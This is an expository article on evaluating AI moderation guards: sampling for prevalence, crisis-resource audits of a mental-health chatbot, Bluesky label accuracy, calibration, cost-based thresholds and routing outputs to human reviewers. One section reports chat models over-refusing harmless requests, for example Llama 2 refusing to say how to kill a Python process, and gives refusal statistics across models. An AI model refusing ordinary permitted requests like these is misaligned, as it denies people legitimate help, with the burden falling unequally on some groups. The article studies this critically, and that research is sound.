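*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. A language model then labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

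Errors in these labels matter more as violations become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, and the labeller wrongly marks just 0.1% of everything else, about half of the violations it reports will be false. They give a correction that uses the labeller's recall r and false positive rate f:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With a measured share of 0.19%, a recall r of 90% and a false positive rate f of 0.1%, the true share is 0.1%. But if f could be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.15%, the true share could be anywhere between about 0.16% and 0.04%. The correction therefore needs a very precise estimate of f, even though f is very small.

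The same problem can make a guard look worse than it is. If annotators read all 9,055 outputs that the invented guard labelled safe and wrongly mark 1% of them unsafe, they add about 90 false misses to the 15 real ones, and the guard's measured recall falls from 55% to 29%. Experts at Pinterest usually find that the labeller's false positives are borderline material close to the policy line, which would mostly be sensitive in a three-way scheme. A second person should therefore recheck every apparent miss before it counts against the guard. This usually takes little work because there are few apparent misses.

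### The Ash audit and the rule of three

Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, has two safeguards for users who mention suicide or self-injury. The chatbot can give details of a crisis line, and a separate classifier can display a banner with similar information. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 randomly selected conversations to find cases in which a user at risk received neither.

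A language model read every conversation four times and looked for signs of risk. Two psychologists reviewed each conversation that the model flagged and the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements. In the first batch, a conversation went to review if the model flagged it in at least one of the four readings. This produced more work than the psychologists could sustain, so the second batch required three flags.

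| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user's abbreviation was ambiguous. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline, and in the third it calmed the user down without mentioning any resources.

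Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800, and in their methods section they define the main measure as a share of the conversations in which clinicians confirmed risk. By that definition, the rate is 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, though the classifier had missed all 80, so they are probably harder than average. If all 456 conversations that the classifier detected also involved real risk, the rate would be 3 out of 536, or 0.56%.

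These figures don't include conversations that the judge missed. To look for those, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 from the 20,000 without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, so its recall in the sample was 100% and its precision was 55% (6 of 11).

With only six cases, the 95% interval for the judge's recall runs from 54.1% to 100%. The researchers used an exact method because the formula above would give a margin of zero when measured recall is 100%. The lower end is the recall at which a judge would have a 2.5% chance of catching all six cases, since 0.541 to the sixth power is 0.025. So the sample is compatible with a judge that misses nearly half of the conversations involving risk.

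Ash had also given crisis resources in all six conversations, so the sample contained no failures. When something happens zero times in n independent cases, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on its true rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 600 conversations, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%.

The 0.5% bound is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of those in the sample involved risk. A chatbot that never gave anyone crisis resources would therefore fail in only about 1% of conversations. Among 20,000 conversations, roughly 200 would involve risk, and the bound allows up to 100 failures, or about half of those 200. Calculating directly from the six cases, with no failures, gives a similar result: an exact upper bound of 39% of the conversations that involve risk.

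To show that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of these conversations, clinicians would need to review about 60 of them and find no failures. Getting those 60 would take about 6,000 random conversations. Showing that Ash fails in fewer than 1% would take about 30,000 random conversations, again with no failures.

The researchers also looked at the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice in four readings, and found no failures. This is useful evidence about conversations just below the stricter December threshold, but not about those the judge never flagged. They also estimate that the full 20,000 contained between 3 and about 5.5 failures, by dividing the three known failures by the judge's recall. This assumes that Ash handles the conversations the judge misses as well as those the judge catches. If a user hints at self-harm in a way that the judge doesn't recognise,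 Ash may well miss it too. However, the study describes one user with a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which Ash recognised and the classifier did not.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research. Outsiders can't check the labels because the conversations are rightly private. The conversations also come only from users who agreed to share their data for research. The random sample is still the most informative part of the study and would be worth repeating with independent clinicians and far more conversations.

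### Precision and recall on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderation service applies, so outsiders can audit them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, September 2026) reports results from two samples. To measure precision, the researchers took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, divided almost equally among nine kinds of harm. To measure recall, they took 1,000 random posts from 2025. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe, and a third broke ties.

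| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labels that Bluesky mostly applies automatically | 0.903 | 0.600 (6 of 10) |
| Labels that rely more on people | 0.755 | 0 (0 of 17) |
| **Overall** | **0.837** | **0.222 (6 of 27)** |

The random sample shows that the service missed most of what the annotators considered harmful, although the labelled posts alone would have suggested that it works fairly well. The automatic labels are mainly for sexual and graphic images. Moderators usually apply the other labels, which cover things like threats and intolerance, only to posts that users report or that come to their attention in some other way.

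These recall figures are imprecise too. The 95% interval for 6 out of 27 is about 9% to 42%, and for 6 out of 10 it is about 26% to 88%. Even 0 out of 17 is compatible with a recall of up to about 16%. If the annotators wrongly marked 1% of the safe posts as unsafe, about 10 of the 27 would actually be safe, and the service's true recall would be nearer 35%. Such mistakes are more likely because the annotators saw replies without the original posts. "Unsafe" in this study also includes nudity and rudeness, so the recall measured here is closer to recall on the non-safe class than on the unsafe class.

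The overall precision of 0.837 also needs weighting, because each kind of harm supplied about 111 posts, even though Bluesky applied the label "porn" 7.4 million times and "threat" fewer than 12,000 times. Precision was 1.000 for porn, 0.892 for threats and 0.509 for rudeness. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky used it gives an overall precision of about 0.95. This figure describes a typical label more fairly, but it is little guide to precision on the labels that need the most judgement.

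Singh and colleagues also searched for misses directly. They took 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and ran them through a reconstruction of Bluesky's automatic rules, which flagged 47. The annotators judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe. In 22 of these, the image classifier had given a relevant score just below Bluesky's threshold, and in the other 14 no rule covered what it had detected. The search found unflagged unsafe posts at about six times the rate of the random sample, so it is a good way to learn why Bluesky misses them. But the researchers are wrong to treat the 36 as a lower bound on lost recall. They selected the posts for their resemblance to harmful content, so the share that is unsafe is not a reliable estimate of the share of all unsafe posts that Bluesky misses.

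### Summary figures for three classes

Macro recall is the plain average of the recall for each class. For the invented guard it is (95.7 + 60 + 55) / 3, or about 70%, while the program that labels everything safe gets 33%. Macro recall improves on accuracy because the unsafe class counts as much as the safe one. But a guard with recall of 96% on safe, 85% on sensitive and 30% on unsafe would also average 70%, and few operators would consider it as good.

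Reporting the lowest recall of any class reveals a weakness that an average can hide. When Lu and colleagues made their case library less balanced, average F1 fell by 14.5 points, but the lowest recall of any label fell by 25.2 points. The lowest recall is of limited use without the name of the class, because low recall on sensitive content calls for a different response from low recall on unsafe content. Small tests also tend to underestimate it. If a guard's true recall is 80% on all three classes and the test has 100 items of each, the lowest measured recall will average about 77% by chance alone.

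Neither figure includes precision or distinguishes between an unsafe output labelled sensitive and one labelled safe.

A precision-recall curve shows the guard's precision at each level of recall as the threshold moves. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For a guard that ranks outputs at random, the area is about equal to the share of unsafe items, which is 0.01 at the example's natural rates and 0.33 with three equal classes. Comparing areas from test sets with different base rates is therefore as misleading as comparing precision.

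The area under the curve also covers thresholds that an operator would never use. One guard can have the larger area because it is very good at finding the most obvious half of the unsafe outputs, while another has better precision at 90% recall. An operator who needs 90% recall should compare the guards at that point, but this is where the curve is least certain. If a test has only 20 unsafe items, going from 90% to 95% recall means catching one more unsafe output, and that output's score can determine how many thousands of safe outputs the guard has to flag.

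## How cautious should the threshold be?

Suppose an operator can only allow or block an output, with no reviewer to send it to. Let p be the probability that the output is unsafe. A wrongly blocked output has a cost of 1, and a missed unsafe output has a cost of C. The expected cost of allowing the output is then p × C, and the expected cost of blocking it is 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper if p × C is larger than 1 − p, which gives this rule:

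block if p > 1 / (1 + C)

A threshold of 50% is right only for an operator who considers blocking a harmless recipe as bad as releasing a guide to making a bomb. The right threshold falls to about 9% if releasing unsafe content is 10 times as bad as blocking safe content, and to about 1% if it is 100 times as bad.

The rule assumes that p is calibrated for the operator's own traffic and that someone with the authority to do so has approved the value of C. It also treats blocking a sensitive output as just as serious a mistake as blocking a safe one.

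### The price in the worked example

At its current threshold, the hypothetical guard catches 55 unsafe outputs and misses 45. Each percentage point added to its false positive rate blocks another 92 safe outputs. Whether that is justified depends on C, the number of wrongly blocked safe outputs considered as bad as one missed unsafe output. One extra catch is enough if C is 100, but it takes ten if C is 10.

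At C = 100, the rule would allow blocking up to 4,500 more safe outputs, another 49% of them, to catch all 45 missed outputs. An operator who finds that absurd doesn't think a miss is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe output.

The cost of four simple policies shows how much depends on C:

| Policy | Unsafe missed | Others blocked | Cost at C = 10 | Cost at C = 100 | Cost at C = 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
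| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Block the label "unsafe" | 45 | 70 | 520 | 4,570 | 45,070 |
| Block "sensitive" too | 15 | 860 | 1,010 | 2,360 | 15,860 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Blocking outputs labelled "sensitive" as well as those labelled "unsafe" becomes worthwhile once C passes about 26. Above roughly 600, the best of the four policies is to switch the chatbot off, because about one in 600 of the outputs that the guard labels safe is unsafe. An operator that blocks only outputs labelled "unsafe" is acting as if C were below about 26, even if its stated policy is to put safety first.

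Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a similar sum to choose between models. The benchmark has about 1,400 items from seven existing safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. The cost per item is:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ has the same role as C. Hu concludes that OLMo-2-7B, a general-purpose model, is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful. It flags only 9.8% of benign items, though it misses 54.1% of harmful ones. But the comparison leaves out the option of having no moderator. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest F1 in the test. With the published error rates, whenever OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen, allowing everything has an even lower one.

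### Can an operator trust the scores?

Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort a guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin. If a guard is 95% confident in every verdict but only 80% of them are correct, its calibration error is 15%.

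The first broad test of guard models found large calibration errors. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 datasets. Average calibration error on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. The error also depended on which chatbot had written the response. The original Llama Guard's error was 10.5% on Llama 2's responses and 49.4% on Solar's.

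On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. If these numbers are right, WildGuard must have been underconfident about many of these prompts, even though Liu and colleagues describe guards as overconfident in general. An F1 that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, so it can't explain most of the 34.9%. An operator needs to know the direction of the error to decide which way to move the threshold.

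Later measurements are mostly better, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In Hu's test, four dedicated guards had an average calibration error of 13% on datasets that did not overlap with their known training data. The average for six general-purpose models was 20.5%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report 8.75% for their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard scores how well the text fits each of the labels "unsafe" and "safe", then compares the two scores. It is slightly worse than Qwen3Guard at ranking unsafe text above safe text, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 92.7 against 94.1, so better ranking doesn't explain its better calibration.

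Temperature scaling, a simple correction, can remove much of the calibration error. It divides the difference between the raw numbers for unsafe and safe by a constant T, which researchers fit on labelled examples. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. Hu needed a T between 2.7 and 9.0 for the general-purpose models, and the correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

Temperature scaling can change decisions at a cautious threshold. Hu's point that it leaves every decision unchanged holds only at a threshold of 0.5. With T = 9, a raw score of 1% becomes about 38%, so an operator who applied a 1% threshold to the raw scores would allow some items with a more than one-in-three chance of being harmful, at least in that test set, where half the items were harmful. Liu and colleagues also found temperature scaling useful for responses. For prompts, they had more success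 with contextual calibration, which corrects a guard's built-in bias towards one label and doesn't need a labelled validation set.

Even a low calibration error is weak evidence about scores near 1%. The measure groups outputs by confidence in the verdict, so with ten bins, outputs scored at 1% and 9% likely to be unsafe fall in the same bin, as safe verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Annotators would have to label about 1,500 outputs scored at 1% to check directly that 1% of them are unsafe, give or take half a percentage point. A guard that gave all 10,000 outputs in the worked example a score of 1% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish unsafe outputs from safe ones.

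### Calibrated for which traffic?

A score can also be right on a test set and wrong in use, because the probability depends on the base rate. If a guard is calibrated on data that is half unsafe, an operator whose traffic is 1% unsafe has to divide the odds by 99:

real odds = test odds × 1/99

A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of being unsafe of 1 to 1 on the test set but 1 to 99 in real use, which is a 1% chance. The ordinary cut-off of 0.5 is therefore almost exactly right for an operator with C = 100 using this guard. Lowering it to 0.01 to be more cautious would block outputs with as little as a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe. At a base rate of 0.3%, the right cut-off would rise to about 0.77.

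This correction matters for LLaDA-Guard, which converts its comparison into a probability as if safe and unsafe were equally likely. Lek and colleagues justify a standard threshold of 0.5 partly on the grounds that operators often don't know their base rate. That is fair for a benchmark, but an operator can estimate its base rate by sampling its traffic. For many other guards, only the developer knows the training mix, so an operator would have to fit the correction on its own labelled sample.

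### The best threshold on SEA-SafeguardBench

You can also choose the threshold that works best on labelled data, without relying on the probabilities. Tasawong and colleagues did this for three models. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, both fine-tuned as guards, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. They conclude that testing every guard at 0.5 can understate how well it performs.

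The peak at 0.1 suggests that these two guards score harmful text too low. If a guard is perfectly calibrated, the threshold with the best F1 is half of that F1, so a peak at 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2. Both guards rank prompts far too well for their best F1 to be that low.

This doesn't make 0.1 a good default. Lek and colleagues report results at 0.5, which was probably much too high for ShieldGemma 27B. That model averaged 71.8 for the area under the precision-recall curve but had an F1 of only 35.7. The same threshold was probably too low for Qwen3Guard 8B on ToxicChat, where the model had an area of 89.8 but an F1 of 68.9. That F1 matches its score in strict mode, which flags more than loose mode and did worse on this dataset.

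F1 also doesn't reflect how much each kind of error matters to the operator. Most of SEA-SafeguardBench has balanced classes, and a threshold that gives a good F1 there could produce more false alarms than an operator can handle when only 1% of outputs are unsafe.

The third model, the general-purpose Gemma-3-it 27B, flagged too much at almost every threshold, and changing the threshold had little effect. Its area under the precision-recall curve for prompts averaged 83.8, higher than either guard's, so its scores rank harmful prompts above safe ones reasonably well. Tasawong and colleagues take the threshold's small effect to mean that an operator can't tune the model much, but the more likely problem is that nearly all of its scores are very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 changes few labels. Temperature scaling would spread the scores out.

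### A deliberately cautious judge

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, defend a system that raises more false alarms than correct ones. It is a language model that reads a whole session between a chatbot therapist and a simulated patient, then reports whether the therapist made certain safety mistakes, such as failing to deal with a crisis. Licensed practitioners labelled the same sessions. For self-harm or harm to others, the results were:

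| | Judge flagged it | Judge did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Violation, according to practitioners** | 21 | 5 |
| **No violation** | 31 | 40 |

Recall is 81%, and precision is 40%. Huang and colleagues say they want this balance in a screening tool, because missing a violation does far more clinical harm than flagging a session needlessly. False alarms also do little harm in their system, since no patient loses a reply because of one. The flags help train the chatbot, and each one takes 0.1 off a reward that can reach 9.

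Their reasoning is sound, but the judge's caution seems to have been accidental. The judge was told to answer yes or no for each kind of mistake, but not that misses are worse, and nobody set a threshold. If a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm, the judge isn't cautious enough on this sample, because flagging all 97 sessions would be better than relying on it. There were only 26 violations, so the 95% interval for recall is wide, about 61% to 93%. Most sessions had only one annotator, so some of the 31 false alarms could be violations that the annotator missed.

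More than a quarter of these sessions contained the violation, but it would be much rarer in ordinary traffic. If 1% of sessions contained it, a judge with the same error rates would find about 81 of the 100 violations in every 10,000 sessions and raise about 4,300 false alarms.

### Who pays for false alarms?

A cautious threshold most obviously hurts people who ask harmless questions in alarming words. Lek and colleagues tested guards on such prompts, including one on how to kill a mosquito. The 2-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 72% of them, WildGuard 23%, Qwen3Guard 8B 20%, LLaDA-Guard 12% and Llama Guard 3 only 5%.

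Chat models make the same mistake when they refuse requests themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with openly available weights, entirely in English. Asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help anyone harm a living being. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look riskier than they are, plus some truly harmful ones, the models varied widely:

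| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama and also answered fewer harmful ones, so part of Llama's over-refusal did not make it safer. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that the two failures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03 across the models. That result depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both. Without it, the OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38, so models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to answer fewer harmful ones. An operator moving the threshold on a single guard still faces the trade-off, whatever the pattern across models.

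The audit also shows why tuning a threshold can go wrong. Two language models judged the replies, and their over-refusal rates for the tested models correlated at 0.990. For unsafe answers to harmful prompts, the correlation was only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They differed most on replies that gave partial or indirect help, or that began with a safety warning. A refusal is usually easy to recognise, whereas deciding whether a hedged answer is harmful takes a policy. (Many of the models also had rates close to zero, which tends to lower a correlation.)

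A tenfold difference in the measured miss rate changes the estimated total harm from misses as much as a tenfold difference in C, and could easily decide whether a lower threshold looks worthwhile. An operator that trusts the false-alarm rate more because it is more stable will underuse the evidence about misses, and may gradually adopt a laxer threshold without deciding to.

To find out which judge was better, one of the researchers read 50 replies on which the two disagreed, and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. Those counts add up to 88, but they could total at most 50 if the researcher gave each reply a single label and the judges had given it different ones. Both counts could be right if many of the disagreements were between "refusal" and "safe answer", and the researcher checked only whether the reply was safe.

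### Unequal burdens

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a message from someone who was proud of being Jewish, which Llama-3-8B refused to discuss in case the answer seemed discriminatory. Some of the models also protected disabled people poorly. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model. Lowering the threshold on a guard with the same error pattern would block more of what Jewish users write about themselves and might still miss abuse of disabled people.

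The effect of a threshold also depends on language. Across the models that Tasawong and colleagues tested, the average area under the precision-recall curve for general prompts was 5.7 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the worst. A guard that ranks text less well in Burmese has to block more harmless Burmese text to reach the same recall. With one threshold for every language, Burmese speakers could get more false alarms, more misses or both, and an overall figure dominated by English would hide this. Separate thresholds can equalise recall, but more harmless Burmese text would still be blocked unless the guard became better at ranking it.

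A less visible harm is that people may stop believing the flags. If the invented guard blocks both the unsafe and sensitive labels, about ten of every eleven blocked outputs are not unsafe. Users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake have good reason to treat the next block as a nuisance and rephrase to get around it, even when it's correct. This harm is hard to capture in C, because each false alarm makes the others a little more harmful.

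### Different thresholds for different harms

A single value of C treats every unsafe output as equally bad. An operator could instead set C at 1,000 for weapon instructions and at 10 for harassment, which gives thresholds of 0.1% and about 9%. If an output might belong to either class, the operator should add up the expected costs:

block if p₁ × C₁ + p₂ × C₂ > probability that the output is harmless

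Suppose an output has a 0.05% chance of being weapon instructions and a 6% chance of being harassment. The operator should block it even though neither probability reaches its threshold, because the expected loss from allowing it is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, while the expected loss from blocking it is about 0.94.

Meta adopted a similar policy for social media posts in January 2025, announcing that it would keep using automated systems to look for high-severity violations but would require more confidence before acting on less serious ones. This raises the threshold where C is low and leaves it unchanged where C is high. Judging whether such a change is worthwhile requires knowing how many wrongful removals it prevents and how many violations it leaves up at each level of severity. A fall in complaints about wrongful removals would reflect only the first of these. The four-level scale in *From Hard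 Refusals to Safe-Completions* is stricter at the top end, because its rule for severe harm ignores likelihood, which amounts to a threshold close to zero.

Very low thresholds are hard to justify with data. Checking that a score of 0.1% is accurate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,000 labelled outputs with that score for a single kind of harm. The guard must also classify the kind of harm correctly. If it misclassifies weapon instructions as a rude joke, it applies the more lenient threshold.

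Wrongly blocking a reply can also do serious harm, so a grave topic doesn't always call for a low threshold. Someone who writes about wanting to die and gets no answer may be worse off than someone who can't get a recipe. If the harm of an unsafe reply in that conversation is scored at 100 and the harm of withholding a good one at 20, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 100), or about 17%. With the usual score of 1 for a wrong block, it would be about 1%.

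## Which outputs should go to a human reviewer, and on what grounds?

Human review gives an operator a third action besides allowing and blocking. Suppose, as before, that wrongly blocking an output costs 1 and missing an unsafe one costs 100. Suppose also that one review costs 0.2 and that the reviewer is always right, which real reviewers are not. If p is the probability that an output is unsafe, the expected costs are:

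- allow: 100p
- block: 1 − p
- review: 0.2

Review is cheaper than allowing if 100p is more than 0.2, so if p is above 0.002. It is cheaper than blocking if 1 − p is more than 0.2, so if p is below 0.8. The operator should therefore allow outputs with less than a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, block those with more than an 80% chance, and have a person read the rest. For any cost of a miss C and cost of a review r, the rule is:

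review if r / C < p < 1 − r

If the operator could only release or block outputs, it would start blocking at about 1%. Most of the range where review is worthwhile lies above that point, so review mainly prevents a cautious operator from blocking harmless outputs. Between 0.2% and 1%, review catches unsafe outputs that the operator would otherwise release.

The cost of a review should include the user's wait as well as the reviewer's pay. If r rises to 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5% and 50%.

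### Chow's rule and learning to defer

In 1970, C. K. Chow set out the classic rule for when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should withhold a label. In its simplest form, every error carries a penalty of 1 and withholding a label carries a penalty of t. The machine should label an item only if the most likely label has a probability of at least 1 − t. With t = 0.2 and two labels, safe and unsafe, a person should review every item whose probability of being unsafe is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the penalty for labelling an unsafe item safe rises to 100, the upper limit stays at 0.8 and the lower one falls to 0.002.

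Chow's rule also implies that review is pointless when there are two labels, both kinds of error are equally bad, and a review counts as more than half as bad as an error. With only two labels, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so accepting it always has a lower expected loss than sending it to review.

Researchers now call this approach selective classification. They usually report coverage, the share of items the model decides by itself, and selective risk, its error rate on those items.

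Selective classification uses only the model's uncertainty to choose items for review, but a reviewer may be no better on those items. If a guard model's uncertainty comes from slang that the reviewer doesn't know either, sending the output for review wastes the reviewer's time. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to account for the other decision-maker's errors when choosing which cases to hand over. This requires records of how reviewers judged similar items, which a new service won't have.

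### Routing rules in the worked example

The invented guard's labels give a rough value of p for each group. Of the outputs it labels unsafe, 44% are actually unsafe, compared with 3.7% of those it labels sensitive and 0.17% of those it labels safe. Under the three-action rule, a person should therefore read everything labelled unsafe or sensitive, and the operator should release everything labelled safe, although 0.17% is only just below the limit of 0.2%.

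The table compares this rule with other routing rules. The operator blocks an unreviewed output if its label is "unsafe" and releases it otherwise.

| Outputs reviewed | Reviews | Unsafe outputs reviewed | Unsafe outputs released | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 | 4,570 |
| Labelled unsafe | 125 | 55 | 45 | 4,525 |
| Labelled sensitive | 820 | 30 | 15 | 1,734 |
| Labelled unsafe or sensitive | 945 | 85 | 15 | 1,689 |
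| The same, plus a random 2% of those labelled safe | 1,126 | 85.3 | 14.7 | 1,695 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

Reviewing the 125 outputs labelled unsafe would not stop any more unsafe outputs, even though nearly half of them really are unsafe, because the operator would have blocked all 125 anyway. The reviewers would only rescue the 70 that were wrongly blocked, which would reduce the total cost by 45. If they instead read 125 outputs chosen at random from those labelled sensitive, they would find between four and five unsafe outputs that would otherwise reach users, which would reduce the total cost by about 430.

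The value of a review therefore depends on what happens without one. If the operator would automatically block every output with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe, reviewers with limited time should start with outputs close to 1%, where blocking and allowing each have an expected loss of about 1. An output with a 50% chance of being unsafe is less urgent, because blocking it has an expected loss of 0.5. But if the operator never blocks anything without a person's approval, reviewers should start with the outputs most likely to be unsafe.

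Randomly checking 2% of the outputs labelled safe adds 181 reviews and finds 0.3 unsafe outputs on average. This costs 36 and prevents 30 in expected harm, so it slightly increases the total cost, but it helps measure how many unsafe outputs the guard labels safe. If the 10,000 outputs are one day's traffic, 100 days of checks would cover about 18,100 outputs and find around 30 unsafe ones. The operator could then estimate that the guard labels between 10 and 21 unsafe outputs safe each day. After only one day, even if reviewers found nothing unsafe among the 181 outputs, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 150 misses in that day's traffic.

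### Uncertainty or toxicity?

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to use a fixed amount of human review. The study predates guards built on large language models and used BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, to detect toxic comments.

For training and a first test, the researchers used about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in a collection where 9.6% of comments were toxic. For a second test, they used about a million comments from roughly 50 English-language news sites, in a collection where 2.5% were toxic. The news comments had different topics and slang from the training data, as real traffic often does.

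Toxicity routing sends the comments with the highest toxicity scores to reviewers first. Uncertainty routing ranks comments by p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5. Kivlichan and colleagues varied the share reviewed from 0.1% to 20% and assumed that reviewers made no mistakes.

They measured how well the model and the reviewers performed together. The simplest of their measures is:

joint accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

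Review efficiency is the share of reviewed items that the model mislabelled. In the worked example, the guard mislabelled 470 of the 945 outputs it labelled unsafe or sensitive, so review efficiency is 50%, and reviewing them all raises accuracy from 92.75% to 97.45%. Review efficiency is 56% for the 125 outputs labelled unsafe, even though reviewing them stops no more unsafe outputs. The measure counts a corrected false alarm and a prevented miss equally.

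Kivlichan and colleagues preferred a measure that covers all thresholds, the area under the ROC curve, recalculated after reviewers have corrected the comments they saw. Without reviewers, this area is the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

By this measure, uncertainty routing beat toxicity routing for every model and at every share reviewed. On Wikipedia comments, changing the routing rule helped more than any change to the model. Overall, uncertainty routing raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, the area by about 0.01, and the area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.05. A likely reason is that the model was already right about most of the comments with the highest toxicity scores, so reviewers had little to correct.

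Toxicity routing overtook uncertainty routing on review efficiency when reviewers could read a large share of the comments, and it did so sooner on the news comments. The researchers suggest that false alarms were more common than misses, so reviewers who read far enough down the toxicity ranking found more errors. Uncertainty routing still gave the larger area under the curve.

The result doesn't show that uncertainty routing is best for a rare unsafe class. Ranking by p(1 − p) gives the same order as the three-action rule if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At C = 100, it puts outputs near 50% ahead of those near 1%, even though reviewing the latter can reduce expected loss more. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of very toxic and very uncertain comments when content can be removed only by a moderator.

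### Tests on newer models

Hu tested uncertainty routing on six general-purpose language models, using a set of items that was about half harmful. If a person reviewed the half that each model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell for every model, and by more than if the person reviewed a random half. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B.

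Some dedicated guards were better than others at ranking their own errors. Averaged over all levels of coverage, selective risk was 6.9% for WildGuard, 8.3% for Aegis, 9.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.4% for ShieldGemma. The average for the general-purpose models was 14.0%. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlapped with some of the tests, which may explain part of their lead.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar test of ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images. When the least confident half of cases was referred, the error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% across all cases. This implies that the guard was wrong about 29% of the cases reviewers would receive. The guard was less confident about images and also made more errors on them.

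These results show that confidence can help find mistakes, but not that the method is practical for live traffic. In the worked example, sending half of the outputs to people would mean 5,000 reviews. The error rates also combine misses with false alarms, so a lower rate could come mostly from fewer false alarms. An operator needs to know how many unsafe outputs remain among those nobody reviews.

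Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. The language model answered yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The second model estimated the chance of an error from that answer, the probabilities behind it and the language model's stated confidence. Seven of the nine authors work at the company Zefr, and the tests did not include dedicated guard models.

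The two inconclusive answers need different responses. Bachar and colleagues propose sending the item to a senior reviewer if evidence is missing, and updating the policy or retraining the model if the policy doesn't cover the case. The second proposal makes sense because a reviewer with the same incomplete policy would have to invent a rule, and the next reviewer might invent a different one.

On a set of English texts, GPT-4o-mini's errors cost $127 without human review. Sending uncertain verdicts to reviewers raised the reported cost to $132–138. The learned rule reduced the cost to $38, with 148 reviews.

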